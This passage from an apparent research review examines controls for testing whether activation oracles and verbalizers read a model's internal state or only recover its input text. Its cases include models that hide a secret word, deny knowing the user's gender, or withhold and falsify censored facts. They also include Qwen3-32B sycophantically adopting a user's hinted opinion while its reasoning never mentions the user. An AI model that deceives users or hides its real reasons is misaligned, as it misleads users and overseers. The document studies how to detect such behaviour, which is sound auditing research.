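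In Lek and colleagues' results, the penalty was always the larger part of the separation (0.91 to 1.86 nats late in training, against a gain of 0.31 to 0.49). They caution that a larger separation can come from more useful matched explanations, more misleading hard negatives, or both. In their pairs, though, the two are closely connected, because each explanation is the matched one for its own text and the hard negative for its partner, whose right answer is the opposite. An explanation that strongly misleads the judge about the partner does so by pointing to the right answer for its own text, so the larger penalty doesn't mean that the explanations mislead more than they inform.

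The pairing also prevents a judge from gaining an advantage by guessing from the question alone, because the same guess is right for one text and wrong for the other. Without an explanation, a judge can only score at chance, as Lek and colleagues found. The same design would work for an activation oracle if a researcher asked one question about both activations in a pair and gave credit only when both answers were right. An oracle that gives the same answer regardless of the activation would then score zero.

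### The same numbers for every problem

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues to tasks unlike those the oracles were trained on. In one experiment, the target model, Qwen3-32B, had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning. The oracle had to predict the target's answer from activations taken before the target began writing it. In one condition the oracle received activations from the whole prompt, and in another it received only those from the formatting tokens that open the assistant's reply.

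The oracle kept returning the same few numbers. Jakkli and colleagues list four problems, whose answers were −8,369, 909, 2,408 and 138. Asked whether the target was about to produce a number, the oracle gave "the number 10" for all four. Asked whether the target was planning an answer, it gave "value of 12" for the first two and "value of 123456789" for the third, and the fourth entry is blank. They write that 10 and 12 appear for every problem, but their table shows 12 for only the first two.

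A verbalizer that gives the same answer for every problem fails the shuffle test, because swapping the activations between problems would not change its answer. One possible explanation is that the target had not yet solved the listed problems, which are long nested expressions that a model may well be unable to solve in a single pass. But Jakkli and colleagues report the same behaviour even for 1 + 1, where this explanation is hard to believe.

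They also raise the possibility that the oracle is consistently biased towards certain numbers but still ranks the right one high among its candidates, though they did not test this rigorously. Comparing the probability the oracle assigns to each right answer when given that problem's activation and when given those of other problems would show whether this is true. Without that comparison, the result shows that the oracle's stated answers were useless here, but it doesn't prove that the oracle read nothing from the activations.

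### Better answers without an activation

Some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive topics or give false answers about them, even though they have learned the facts. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could reveal the facts these models withhold. They used Qwen3 models and prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. As a control, they repeated the runs without injecting any activations.

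Without activations, the oracle answered as well or better and gave the censored information more readily. That information probably came from the oracle's own weights, because the oracle began as a copy of Qwen and had learned the same facts in training. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training it to answer questions about hidden information also weakened the restrictions that stop the original model from sharing such information. Without this control, a fluent account of Tiananmen Square from the oracle would have looked like hidden knowledge successfully extracted from the censored model.

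The control shows that the oracle could give good answers on these topics without the activations, but the activations may still have had an effect. If the oracle gave less information when it had them, they may have made it more cautious, for instance by carrying some trace of the target's refusal. An ablation study should therefore compare the answers themselves as well as their quality. The experiment used only three sensitive prompts, so it is more useful as an example of what can go wrong than as an estimate of how often it does.

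The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends making the no-activation run a standard check for activation oracles. Li and colleagues had already called for experimental controls for verbalization methods in general.

### Off-topic activations and false alarms

When a test looks for one particular concept, such as a secret word, a researcher can also take activations from a moment when the concept is irrelevant. The rate at which the verbalizer still names the concept is a baseline that results on relevant text must exceed. Bersia and Gaintseva measured this baseline in their experiments with the Taboo models. They ran 100 unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?", three times each and asked the oracle for the secret word as usual.

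For cooperative models, a judge found the exact word in none of the base oracle's 250 off-topic answers. On hints, the judge found it in 76 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the word and the training mix. The oracle's average probability for the right word was at most 0.0014 off topic and at least 0.475 on hints. So the base oracle wasn't producing "moon" or "leaf" whenever someone asked for a secret word.

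However, the off-topic activations still contained information about the models they came from. Simple probes could identify which of the five words a model had been trained on, or that it was the original model, with at least 98 percent accuracy (chance is about 17 percent). Bersia and Gaintseva note that the probes may have learned to recognise individual models, since activations from the same models appeared in both training and test data. Either way, a correct answer on an off-topic prompt could have come from the prior or from a lasting trace of the secret word. They treat high off-topic recovery as a sign of bias or fabrication, but that interpretation would have been unsafe if the oracle had scored above zero.

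Off-topic prompts can also set the floor too low. The oracle may guess a number if the text is about multiplication, but a common noun if it sounds like a guessing game. A closer comparison uses a hint from a model with a different secret word, so the text still sounds like the game.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for NLAs. It uses a set of fine-tuned models, each associated with a different word. The verbalizer describes the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. A grid shows the percentage of each model's descriptions that mention each word. Cells on the diagonal show correct identifications, and the other cells show false alarms.

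False alarms were rare for most words, but "book" and "song" came up for many models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of unrelated models. According to the paper, this explains why the "book" and "song" models had scored so much better than many others. Part of the 40 percent comes from lenient scoring, because a description counted if any of four samples contained the word. If the samples were independent, a 12 percent chance per sample would produce this rate (1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40). Correct identifications were scored just as leniently, so the comparison is still fair. A researcher who has already run the verbalizer on several models needs no new outputs for this control.

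Counting duplicate outputs is an even simpler check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers to reconstruct a source text from a single activation, and measured how often an output was identical to the output for another input. The rate was at most 0.4 percent for every version in their main comparison, so these verbalizers were not repeating a stock text. The same count would have caught the repeated answer "the number 10" in the arithmetic experiment.

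A low duplicate rate is only a minimum requirement, because a verbalizer can invent something different each time. Unique outputs can also be poor because they repeat themselves. In one version that Zhao and colleagues tested, only 0.1 percent of outputs were duplicates, but in 55.5 percent of all outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions.

### What each control rules out

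None of these comparisons can detect text inversion. A swapped activation comes from a different text, so a verbalizer that relies on inversion will answer about the wrong text, and its accuracy will fall just as if it had been reading the target's thoughts. In the example with 200 texts, a verbalizer that recovered every text perfectly and judged it correctly would reach the maximum gap of 32 points. Closely matched pairs don't help either, because a verbalizer that recovers "Alice lent Bob a book" can tell from the text who lent it. Ruling out text inversion requires tests in which the text stays the same while the target's state changes.

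The table lists which explanations remain when a verbalizer does better with the true activation than with the control.

| Control | Pure prior | Disruption by a strange input | Recognising only the topic | Text inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No activation | Ruled out only if the control's answers look normal | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Zero vector | Ruled out only if the control's answers look normal | Possible | Possible | Possible |
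| Average vector | Ruled out only if the control's answers look normal | Less likely | Possible | Possible |
| Norm-matched random vector | Ruled out only if the control's answers look normal | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Another example's activation (shuffle gap) | Ruled out | Largely ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Closely matched example's activation | Ruled out | Largely ruled out | Ruled out if both examples share the topic | Possible |
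| Off-topic activation | Ruled out as a fixed stock answer | Largely ruled out | Possible | Possible |

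## Is the verbalizer reading the model's state or recovering the input text?

Ablation and shuffle tests can't detect text inversion, so researchers need other tests of whether a verbalizer does more than recover the input text. They can give the text to a model that receives no activations and compare its score with the verbalizer's. They can also keep the text the same, change the target model's internal state, and see whether the verbalizer's answer changes.

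### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues compared verbalizers with a text-only model on fact questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers. Each item pairs a text fragment with a question about its subject. For example, the fragment "The iPhone 4s can also run iOS" comes with a question about which company developed the product. The word "Apple" isn't in the fragment, so a verbalizer that answers "Apple" seems to have found the answer in the target's activations.

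Li and colleagues tested two verbalizers. LIT (latent interpretation tuning), the method of Pan and colleagues, received one layer's activations for every token in the fragment, while Patchscopes received only the last token's activation. The text-only model was an ordinary copy of the same model that received the fragment and the question as a normal prompt. The comparison used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Llama3) and Ministral-8B-Instruct, each serving as both target and verbalizer. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

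| Task (number of questions) | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country (128) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a food comes from (36) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Position an athlete plays (1,344) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sport an athlete plays (1,088) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product (864) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star (176) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
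| **Average, Llama3** | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| **Average, Ministral** | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The task rows are for Llama3. On average, the text-only model matched LIT with Llama3 and beat it with Ministral, although three-quarters of its lead with Ministral came from the constellation questions. It scored far higher than Patchscopes with both models.

The exact tie with Llama3 depends on giving each task equal weight, as Li and colleagues did, so that 36 questions about food count as much as 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counted equally, LIT would lead by 0.71 to 0.66 with Llama3, while the text-only model would still lead by 0.69 to 0.66 with Ministral. LIT would lead with Llama3 because it scored significantly higher on the two athlete tasks.

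That advantage may come from the 20-token limit on answers rather than from the target's internal state. LIT learned in training to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model often writes an introduction first and can run out of tokens before it reaches the answer. A higher limit would therefore probably raise the text-only scores.

The Patchscopes scores are uncertain for a different reason. When Li and colleagues ran the same experiment with inputs processed one at a time instead of in parallel, the Llama3 average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which they attribute to non-determinism in the method. The higher score is still well below 0.64, even though Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of the verbalizer.

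### Rebuilding the text and then answering

These scores show that the text is enough to answer the questions, but a verbalizer never receives the text. To find out whether the activations contain enough of it, Li and colleagues used a procedure they call inversion then interpretation:

1. The target processes a fragment, and the researchers copy its activations from layer 15.
2. A separate inversion model turns the activations back into text. Li and colleagues trained this model on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, and rewarded it only for reproducing the original passage. Its training data did not include the fact questions.
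3. An ordinary language model receives the rebuilt text and the question, without any activations, and writes the answer.

The third step receives information only as written text. If this procedure scores as well as a verbalizer, recovering the input text and answering from general knowledge is enough to explain the verbalizer's score.

The table shows the average over the six tasks when the third step used an untuned copy of the target. For single activations, the inversion model was T5-Base, an older and much smaller language model. It reconstructed Llama3's input text more accurately than Llama3 did.

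| Activations supplied | Method | Llama3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Every token | Rebuilt text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Last token only | Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Last token only | Rebuilt text | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With activations from every token, the inversion model reproduced the fragments almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Answers based on the reconstructed text were therefore about as accurate as those based on the original.

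The best BLEU score for text rebuilt from a single Llama3 activation was only 13. Even so, the rebuilt text scored higher than Patchscopes on currencies, foods and companies, and lower on positions, sports and constellations. If Patchscopes were also limited to one attempt per question, using the layer 15 activation, its average would fall to about 0.10. Li and colleagues write that inversion always scores higher under these matched conditions, but their own tables include exceptions. For instance, LIT scored 0.68 on athletes' positions from layer 15 alone, compared with 0.58 for the rebuilt text.

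The single-activation reconstructions are hard to interpret because of their errors. For example, T5-Base turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are soccer grounds, so someone could still use the reconstruction to answer a question about the sport correctly. T5-Base may have filled in a famous stadium that fit the phrase, or it may have decoded from the target model's activation that Pizza Hut Park is a soccer ground, which the fragment doesn't mention.

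Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reconstruction could carry information of this kind, but consider it unlikely because the training rewarded exact copying. That argument is strong when exact copying is possible, but when the inversion model can't recover the name, information about the kind of place would improve its guess, so training would reward using it. The single-activation result is therefore weaker evidence for pure text recovery than the result with every token.

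### What equal scores prove

If a model without activations does as well as the verbalizer, the benchmark can't show that the verbalizer has privileged information. A high score on these fact questions may mean only that the activations still identify the subject of the text. That is useful to check, but it doesn't show what the target knows or how it processes the text.

Equal scores don't prove that the verbalizer ignores the activations. LIT was never given the fragments, so to name the right currency 79 percent of the time, it must have gotten the country from the activations. It may then have supplied the currency from its own memory, or it may have read "dollar" directly from the activations. Both routes give the same answer when the target and verbalizer began as the same model, so Li and colleagues also tested targets trained on invented people.

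Researchers cannot rule out text recovery by choosing their questions carefully. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that a transformer language model turns different input texts into different sequences of activations. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts that produced the same activations, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the activations. The full activations therefore contain the text in principle, although a verbalizer may not have learned to extract it.

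The reverse also holds, because anyone with the text and the target's weights can run the target and reproduce its activations. In that sense, the text and the activations contain the same information. Information is privileged when someone who has only the text can't easily work it out. A verbalizer copied from the target has almost the same weights, so the text alone can be nearly as informative to it as the activations. The gap is larger if the target has had further training that the verbalizer hasn't.

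### Identical words from different prompts

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues tested whether Karvonen and colleagues' oracles responded to a change in the target's state when the activations came from the same words. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version without enough information to solve it. For example, the complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gives only its floor area.

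They then had Qwen3-32B reason about both versions and picked 54 phrases from its reasoning that don't indicate whether the prompt was complete, such as "No, because it's a". They gave the oracle the activations from these phrases and asked whether the model was missing information.

| Prompt | Words that supplied the activations | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
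| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The first and third rows use identical words, but in the third row the model has been struggling with an unsolvable problem. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never named the missing item, although the post's opening summary lists one correct identification. When the prompt was complete, everything the oracle reported as missing was invented.

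The oracle seems to have responded to the model's words rather than detected its confusion, because the 19-point gap between the first two rows disappeared when Jakkli and colleagues replaced the model's own words with the copied ones.

This test keeps only the probed words fixed, and the rest of the prompt still differs. Activations carry information forward from earlier tokens, so an oracle could have detected the missing dimensions by recovering the whole prompt. A success would have been ambiguous, but the failure suggests that the oracle neither detected the confusion nor recovered the distant text.

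The activations at these phrases may also carry little information about whether the prompt is complete, which would leave the oracle little to detect. Jakkli and colleagues didn't train a probe to check this. The 54 phrases come from only 25 pairs of problems, so they are not 54 independent tests. The oracle's probabilities may also have changed even where its classification didn't.

### Changing the reasoning before "Wait"

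A reasoning model often stops partway through a solution, writes "Wait" and goes back to check or change something. Jakkli and colleagues took cases in which the oracle had correctly identified why the model went back, and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model went back for a different reason. The oracle received activations from the same tokens as before, such as ". Wait,", so it had to get the new reason from what those activations carried over from earlier text.

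In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. It originally used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle reported that the model was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checked the last digit and wrote that this "only checks the units digit" just before "Wait". The oracle now reported uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit".

This looks like an oracle following the model's reasoning, but the key words came directly before the probed tokens. The same was true of every successful update:

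| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Correct, repeating a word from just before the probed tokens | 8 |
| Unchanged | 5 |
| Changed, but wrong | 2 |

The eight correct updates show that the oracle used the activations, since the edit did not change the tokens. But the oracle was trained extensively to predict neighbouring text, so it should be good at recovering a word from the previous sentence.

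The test can't exclude the more favourable explanation that the oracle read the model's state. If the model has just written that it checked only one digit, the last digit is also a sensible description of what it is uncertain about. An oracle that read this uncertainty could therefore use the same words as one that recovered the sentence. To separate the two explanations, the edit would have to put the new mistake much further back and leave the last several sentences before "Wait" unchanged.

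Fifteen cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they may not be typical. Many edits made the model stop turning back or turn back for an unrelated reason, and all fifteen cases came from problems where the oracle had originally succeeded.

### Why is the model about to backtrack?

The edited cases were a follow-up to a larger study of backtracking. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems with Qwen3-32B and used a language model to find about 2,300 points where Qwen turned back or changed its approach. They chose points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one example, Qwen concludes the result is −4006 and then writes, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again."

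They supplied activations from the five tokens before the turn, from the turn and the full stop before it, or from both. They asked whether the model was missing information, uncertain about something or considering alternatives, and if so, what.

They required answers to be specific as well as correct, because the oracle's answers were often too vague to be wrong. For example, an answer could be that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit almost any arithmetic problem. In a separate sample of 77 probes across 33 solutions, a language model classified 49 percent of the oracle's answers as vague or generic.

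About 230 answers, or 10 percent, were both correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone. That left roughly 100, which they report as 5 percent.

The 5 percent could be too low or too high as an estimate of how often the oracle read the model's state. The filter may have removed some answers that the oracle did read from the activations, because it could have read them there even when the text was enough to answer the question. Some of the remaining answers may have been lucky guesses, since arithmetic problems offer only a limited number of things to be uncertain about. A shuffle test would have shown how often guesses succeed.

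In a separate baseline, a language model given only the probed tokens got none of 181 cases right. When it was also given the user's prompt, it got 51 right. So the prompt alone can explain a good part of the oracle's apparent success at describing the model's uncertainty. Jakkli and colleagues say that the oracle did better than both baselines, but they don't give its score on the same 181 cases.

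The oracle might have done better with more activations. Bauer and colleagues tested the original oracle on a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B and scored its answers out of 5. It averaged 1.26 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. When Qwen3-8B was given the full text and the same question, it did about as well as the oracle did with 20 activations and worse than the oracle did with 50.

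An oracle that only recovered the input text shouldn't beat a copy of the same model that is given all of that text. But the oracle had been trained to answer questions about another model, and the ordinary Qwen3-8B had not. A fairer comparison would train the text-only model too. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model this way, early in their project, using the same objective and the text from which the activations were computed. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence.

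If that result held on every task, they argue, oracles would offer no advantage for monitoring a model, because a trained reader of the text could do the same job. Oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information and help audit models that differ from the one the oracle came from.

### Detecting sycophancy

In the sycophancy test, the text reveals less. Jakkli and colleagues took questions from Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral disputes, and selected about 200 prompts where a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen3-32B's answer from A to B. In its reasoning, the model defended B on the merits and never mentioned the user. The researchers tested the oracle on 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without, asking questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

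Given activations from the model's whole reply, the oracle separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.60, where chance is 0.5. (The post's summary gives about 0.55.) The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes the oracles as performing at or near chance on this task and on the other two tasks that control for text inversion.

Twenty prompts are too few for a firm conclusion in either direction. If each prompt counts once, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with a true AUC anywhere from roughly 0.35 to 0.85. The oracle could therefore be detecting nothing, or it could be fairly good.

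To show that the activations contained the information, Jakkli and colleagues trained a probe on them. The probe reached an AUC of 0.77, but they scored it on its training examples, and they note that it may have memorised them. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit a small set of examples even if the labels are random.

Even on a held-out test, the probe could separate the groups by detecting which answer the reasoning supported, because every prompt with a hint led to answer B and every prompt without one led to answer A. Adding prompts in which the hint favours A, the answer the model would have given anyway, would mean that hinted prompts no longer always led to B. Until someone runs that version, the probe's score isn't evidence that the oracle missed a detectable sign of sycophancy.

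Bauer and colleagues got a much higher AUC from the same oracle on their own version of the task. They argue that the poor result was mostly an artefact of the oracle's tendency to answer "No". This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, which that tendency would affect only if they had calculated it from the yes-or-no answers instead of the probabilities. The small sample is another possible explanation.

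### Where oracles go beyond the visible words

Jakkli and colleagues also found tasks on which the activations clearly helped the oracle. They gave it activations from a segment of the model's reasoning and asked for the tokens just before or just after that segment. The baseline was a language model that received only the words of the segment. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of predicted tokens that were correct with the share of correct tokens that were predicted.

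| Tokens to predict | Oracle | Language model with the segment's words |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | 45% | 19.5% |
| Next | 38% | 29.8% |

The gap on previous tokens is strong evidence that the oracle reads its activations, because the earlier text is hard to guess from the segment's words alone. But the oracle is recovering earlier text, so this is successful text inversion.

The 8-point gap in predicting the next tokens doesn't establish that the oracle detects what the model is about to write, because the oracle may have recovered some earlier context and used it to improve its predictions. Next-token prediction could in principle show this, but it would need a baseline that is given all of the preceding text.

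The steering test is harder to explain by text recovery. To steer a model, researchers add a vector that represents a concept to its activations while it runs. Jakkli and colleagues used a vector for "pirate" at various strengths. At a strength of 0.15, the model's reply was almost identical to the unsteered one, and a language model given the reply detected no change, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". The effect became obvious in the text only at higher strengths, such as 0.5, where the model greeted the user with "Ahoy, matey!". At 1.0, the model wrote only a string of fours and the oracle returned empty answers.

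At a steering strength of 0.15, the visible text contained no pirates or oceans, so the oracle is very unlikely to have got the theme from the text. The evidence is still limited to one concept, and steering with a norm-matched random vector would be a useful check on whether any disturbance makes the oracle produce sea-themed output.

Models with hidden training offer a similar test, because two of them can have different internal states while processing the same text. Karvonen and colleagues designed their evaluations to require information that was absent from the input text, although their training tasks did not require such information. In a particularly clean version of Bersia and Gaintseva's Taboo experiment, the base oracle usually named the secret word even when the model's reply was a fixed neutral phrase, which text inversion can't account for.

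Jakkli and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of success may be related, citing earlier work that fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose may add a large, constant vector to its activations, much as steering does. An oracle could learn to name such a vector without being able to read the target's reasoning about a particular problem. This would explain why the same oracles can detect a faint pirate theme or a secret word but can't identify which dimension of a swimming pool is missing.

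## Does the answer come from the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's?

When a verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, an answer it read from the activation looks the same as one it produced from its own knowledge. Researchers can tell these answers apart only if the two models have learned different things.

Suppose the target has learned one answer to a question, t, and the verbalizer would give a different one from memory, v. Over many questions, a researcher can measure how often the verbalizer's output y matches each:

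A_target = P(y = t)

A_verbalizer = P(y = v)

A verbalizer that reports the target's knowledge has a high A_target, and one that relies on its own has a high A_verbalizer.

An unrelated verbalizer would differ from the target in knowledge without any fine-tuning, but it may read the target's activations poorly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama3's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79 percent when Llama3 read its own. Ministral's best score on any of the six tasks was 20 percent, and its errors included placing paella in Japan. In practice, the verbalizer therefore has to be closely related to the target, and researchers create the difference in knowledge by fine-tuning one of the two.

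### Three versions of PersonaQA

To test this, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, about 36,000 texts in all. The researchers fine-tuned a target model on these texts but did not train the verbalizer on them.

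The dataset has three versions:

- In the original, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the attributes move between people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
- In the fantasy version, both names and attributes are made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

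The target reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer has to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". In the original version, a verbalizer can recover the name and guess the country from it. In the shuffled version, that guess is usually wrong, but guessing a popular answer can still be right. In the fantasy version, guessing a popular answer can't work either, because the verbalizer has never seen the answers.

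The table shows how often LIT, the trained verbalizer, gave the right answer with Llama3. In the last column, the activations come from the target that learned the shuffled facts, but the answers are scored against the original facts, which that target never learned.

| Attribute | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy | Shuffled target, original facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% | 94% |
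| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 0% | 49% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% | 36% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% | 42% |

For countries, A_target is 3 percent and A_verbalizer is about 94 percent, if we treat the original facts as what the verbalizer would guess from a name. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbalizer typically gave the country that fit his name. It gave the fitting country more often than when the target had learned that country, so teaching the target those facts didn't help the verbalizer report them.

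As with the currency questions, LIT must still have recovered the subject's name from the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that LIT then answered from its own knowledge of the world. But the target also started as Llama3, so it too had presumably learned before fine-tuning that the name sounds Pakistani. Its activations could contain that older association, and LIT could have read it there. The shuffled result therefore shows that LIT didn't report the facts from fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which model supplied the stereotype.

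The results with Ministral show that beating a text-only baseline isn't enough to establish that a verbalizer is using privileged information. On the original version, LIT named the right country every time, while a model given only the text scored 3 percent, mostly because it refused or wrote replies that ran past the 20-token limit. On the shuffled version, LIT's accuracy dropped to 1 percent.

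### Patchscopes and lucky hits

To test whether luck explains Patchscopes' scores on shuffled sports and board games, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary chat model each question 32 times without any activations and counted the question as correct if any reply was right. The chat model scored 19 percent on both tasks, while Patchscopes scored 24 percent on sports and 27 percent on board games. They attribute the remaining gap to the chat model's wordiness.

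A second comparison is more direct because it changes only the target. In a reverse swap, described in the caption of the label-swapping table, the target has learned the original facts, but the researchers score the answers against the shuffled ones. Neither method did noticeably better when the target had learned the shuffled facts. Patchscopes averaged 12 percent over the six attributes, compared with 11 percent in the reverse swap, and LIT averaged about 4 percent in both cases.

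### What a score of zero means

The fantasy target had learned its facts. When it completed sentences about the people directly, its accuracy ranged from 50 percent on board games to 92 percent on music genres, while an untrained model scored zero. A lack of knowledge in the target therefore doesn't explain the verbalizers' failure.

A verbalizer may fail to give the right answer because the activation doesn't contain it. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text requires it. Nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" requires the name of a board game, so the target may not have retrieved one by that point, and even a perfect verbalizer couldn't recover it from the activation.

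Vocabulary is another possible cause. To name "Zephyrball", a verbalizer must build a word it has never seen from several tokens, guided by a pattern the target learned during fine-tuning. A verbalizer could recover that the person plays an unfamiliar ball game and still score zero. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are ordinary words.

### Teaching the verbalizer about the invented world

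Li and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with invented facts. In the first, they fine-tuned both the target and the verbalizer on a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people but at most ten possible answers per attribute, and then trained the verbalizer to read activations. In the second, the verbalizer was still fine-tuned on the fantasy dataset, but the target was plain Llama3, which had not been trained on the invented facts. The table gives LIT's accuracy in each experiment, along with the accuracy of a simple probe trained on the fine-tuned target's activations.

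| Attribute | Both models trained | Probe | Only the verbalizer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Food | 25% | 38% | 45% |
| Drink | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Music genre | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Sport | 15% | 25% | 26% |
| Board game | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| **Average** | 24% | 25% | 27% |

In the first experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on 160 of the 200 people and tested it on the other 40, whom only the target had learned about. The verbalizer had learned the vocabulary of the invented world but not the answers for these 40. This design complicates their interpretation of the experiment as a sign that a verbalizer succeeds only when it shares the target's knowledge. If the verbalizer did better than guessing, the extra accuracy would have come from the target, which is the opposite of the problem they describe.

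It is unclear whether LIT did better than guessing. With at most ten possible answers, always giving the most common one is right at least 10 percent of the time, and more often if the answers are unevenly distributed. LIT's 24 percent could come partly from reading the activations and partly from guessing. Patchscopes averaged 35 percent, but it had 32 attempts, and with so few possible answers it could easily reach that score by luck. If each attempt had an independent 1.5 percent chance of containing the right answer, at least one would succeed 38 percent of the time (1 − 0.985³²).

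Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero in the second experiment, because the target has no facts about these people. LIT named the right favourite food 45 percent of the time. None of that accuracy can have come from the target's knowledge, so the result is clear evidence that a verbalizer can supply facts its target lacks.

However, a verbalizer that always answers and has learned a short list of options will sometimes guess right, so zero is too strict a standard. The scores are also too low for simple recitation. In a direct test before it learned to read activations, the verbalizer recalled 97 percent of the sports in its training data, yet LIT's score here was only 26 percent. The verbalizer may have recognised some of the names and guessed for the rest. Giving it the activation of a different person's name would show how much of the 45 percent depended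 on the name.

The first experiment used people the verbalizer had never encountered, while Li and colleagues describe the second as using names it knew. Because the two groups may differ, we can't safely conclude from the similar averages, 24 and 27 percent, that an informed target adds nothing.

### When the target supplies only the first name

Li and colleagues also reversed the task. They gave the target a list of shuffled attributes ending in "Their name is" and tried to name the person using Patchscopes. The verbalizer had learned the names from the original version of PersonaQA, where they were paired with different attributes. Each activation was inserted at the same layer it came from.

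When the target had also learned only the original facts, the verbalizer never produced any part of the right name. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer got part of the name right in 14 percent of cases at the last two layers tested, but it never got the full name.

Li and colleagues explain that the target was already about to write the first name. An activation from a late layer, inserted at the same depth in the verbalizer, lets the verbalizer finish the target's computation, much as the logit lens would. This is a limited kind of reading, but the verbalizer was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the target. The surname had to come from the verbalizer, whose own facts led to a different answer.

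### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can recover facts that a target learned in fine-tuning and that aren't in its input. The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with guidance from Li and colleagues. The rebuilt version has 100 people and 50,000 texts. They fine-tuned targets on it, then gave the oracles the targets' activations from "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

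Each oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, before that model learned anything about these people. On the open models (8 to 70 billion parameters), accuracy rose from about 5 percent for an untrained verbalizer to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 percent.

The 14 percent should be compared with a better baseline than the untrained verbalizer. Training also teaches an oracle to give short, plausible answers, and an oracle that often answers "pizza" or "football" will sometimes be right by chance. Karvonen and colleagues note that many answers apply to only three to five of the 100 people. Always guessing one of those would be right 3 to 5 percent of the time, but guessing a more popular answer could do better. Running the same oracle on the original model with the same names would measure the effect of guessing.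 The 35 percent on Haiku is much harder to explain by guessing, since a few answers would have to be very common for every attribute.

There is also no good estimate of the highest possible score. The dataset has too few examples of each answer to train a probe. The fine-tuned targets answered open questions with over 80 percent accuracy, but got only about 55 percent (chance is 50 percent) on yes/no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly.

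On those yes/no questions, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the targets they were reading. Half the answers were "yes" and half were "no", so an oracle that had never learned the facts could hardly have outperformed its target from memory.

Their strongest evidence comes from traits that affect everything a model says. Besides the Taboo models, they tested models that had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The target's prompt was "What gender do you have on file for me?", which doesn't reveal the answer. The oracle named the right gender about 97 percent of the time. If the two kinds of model were equally common in the test, an oracle that relied on its own assumptions would be right half the time.

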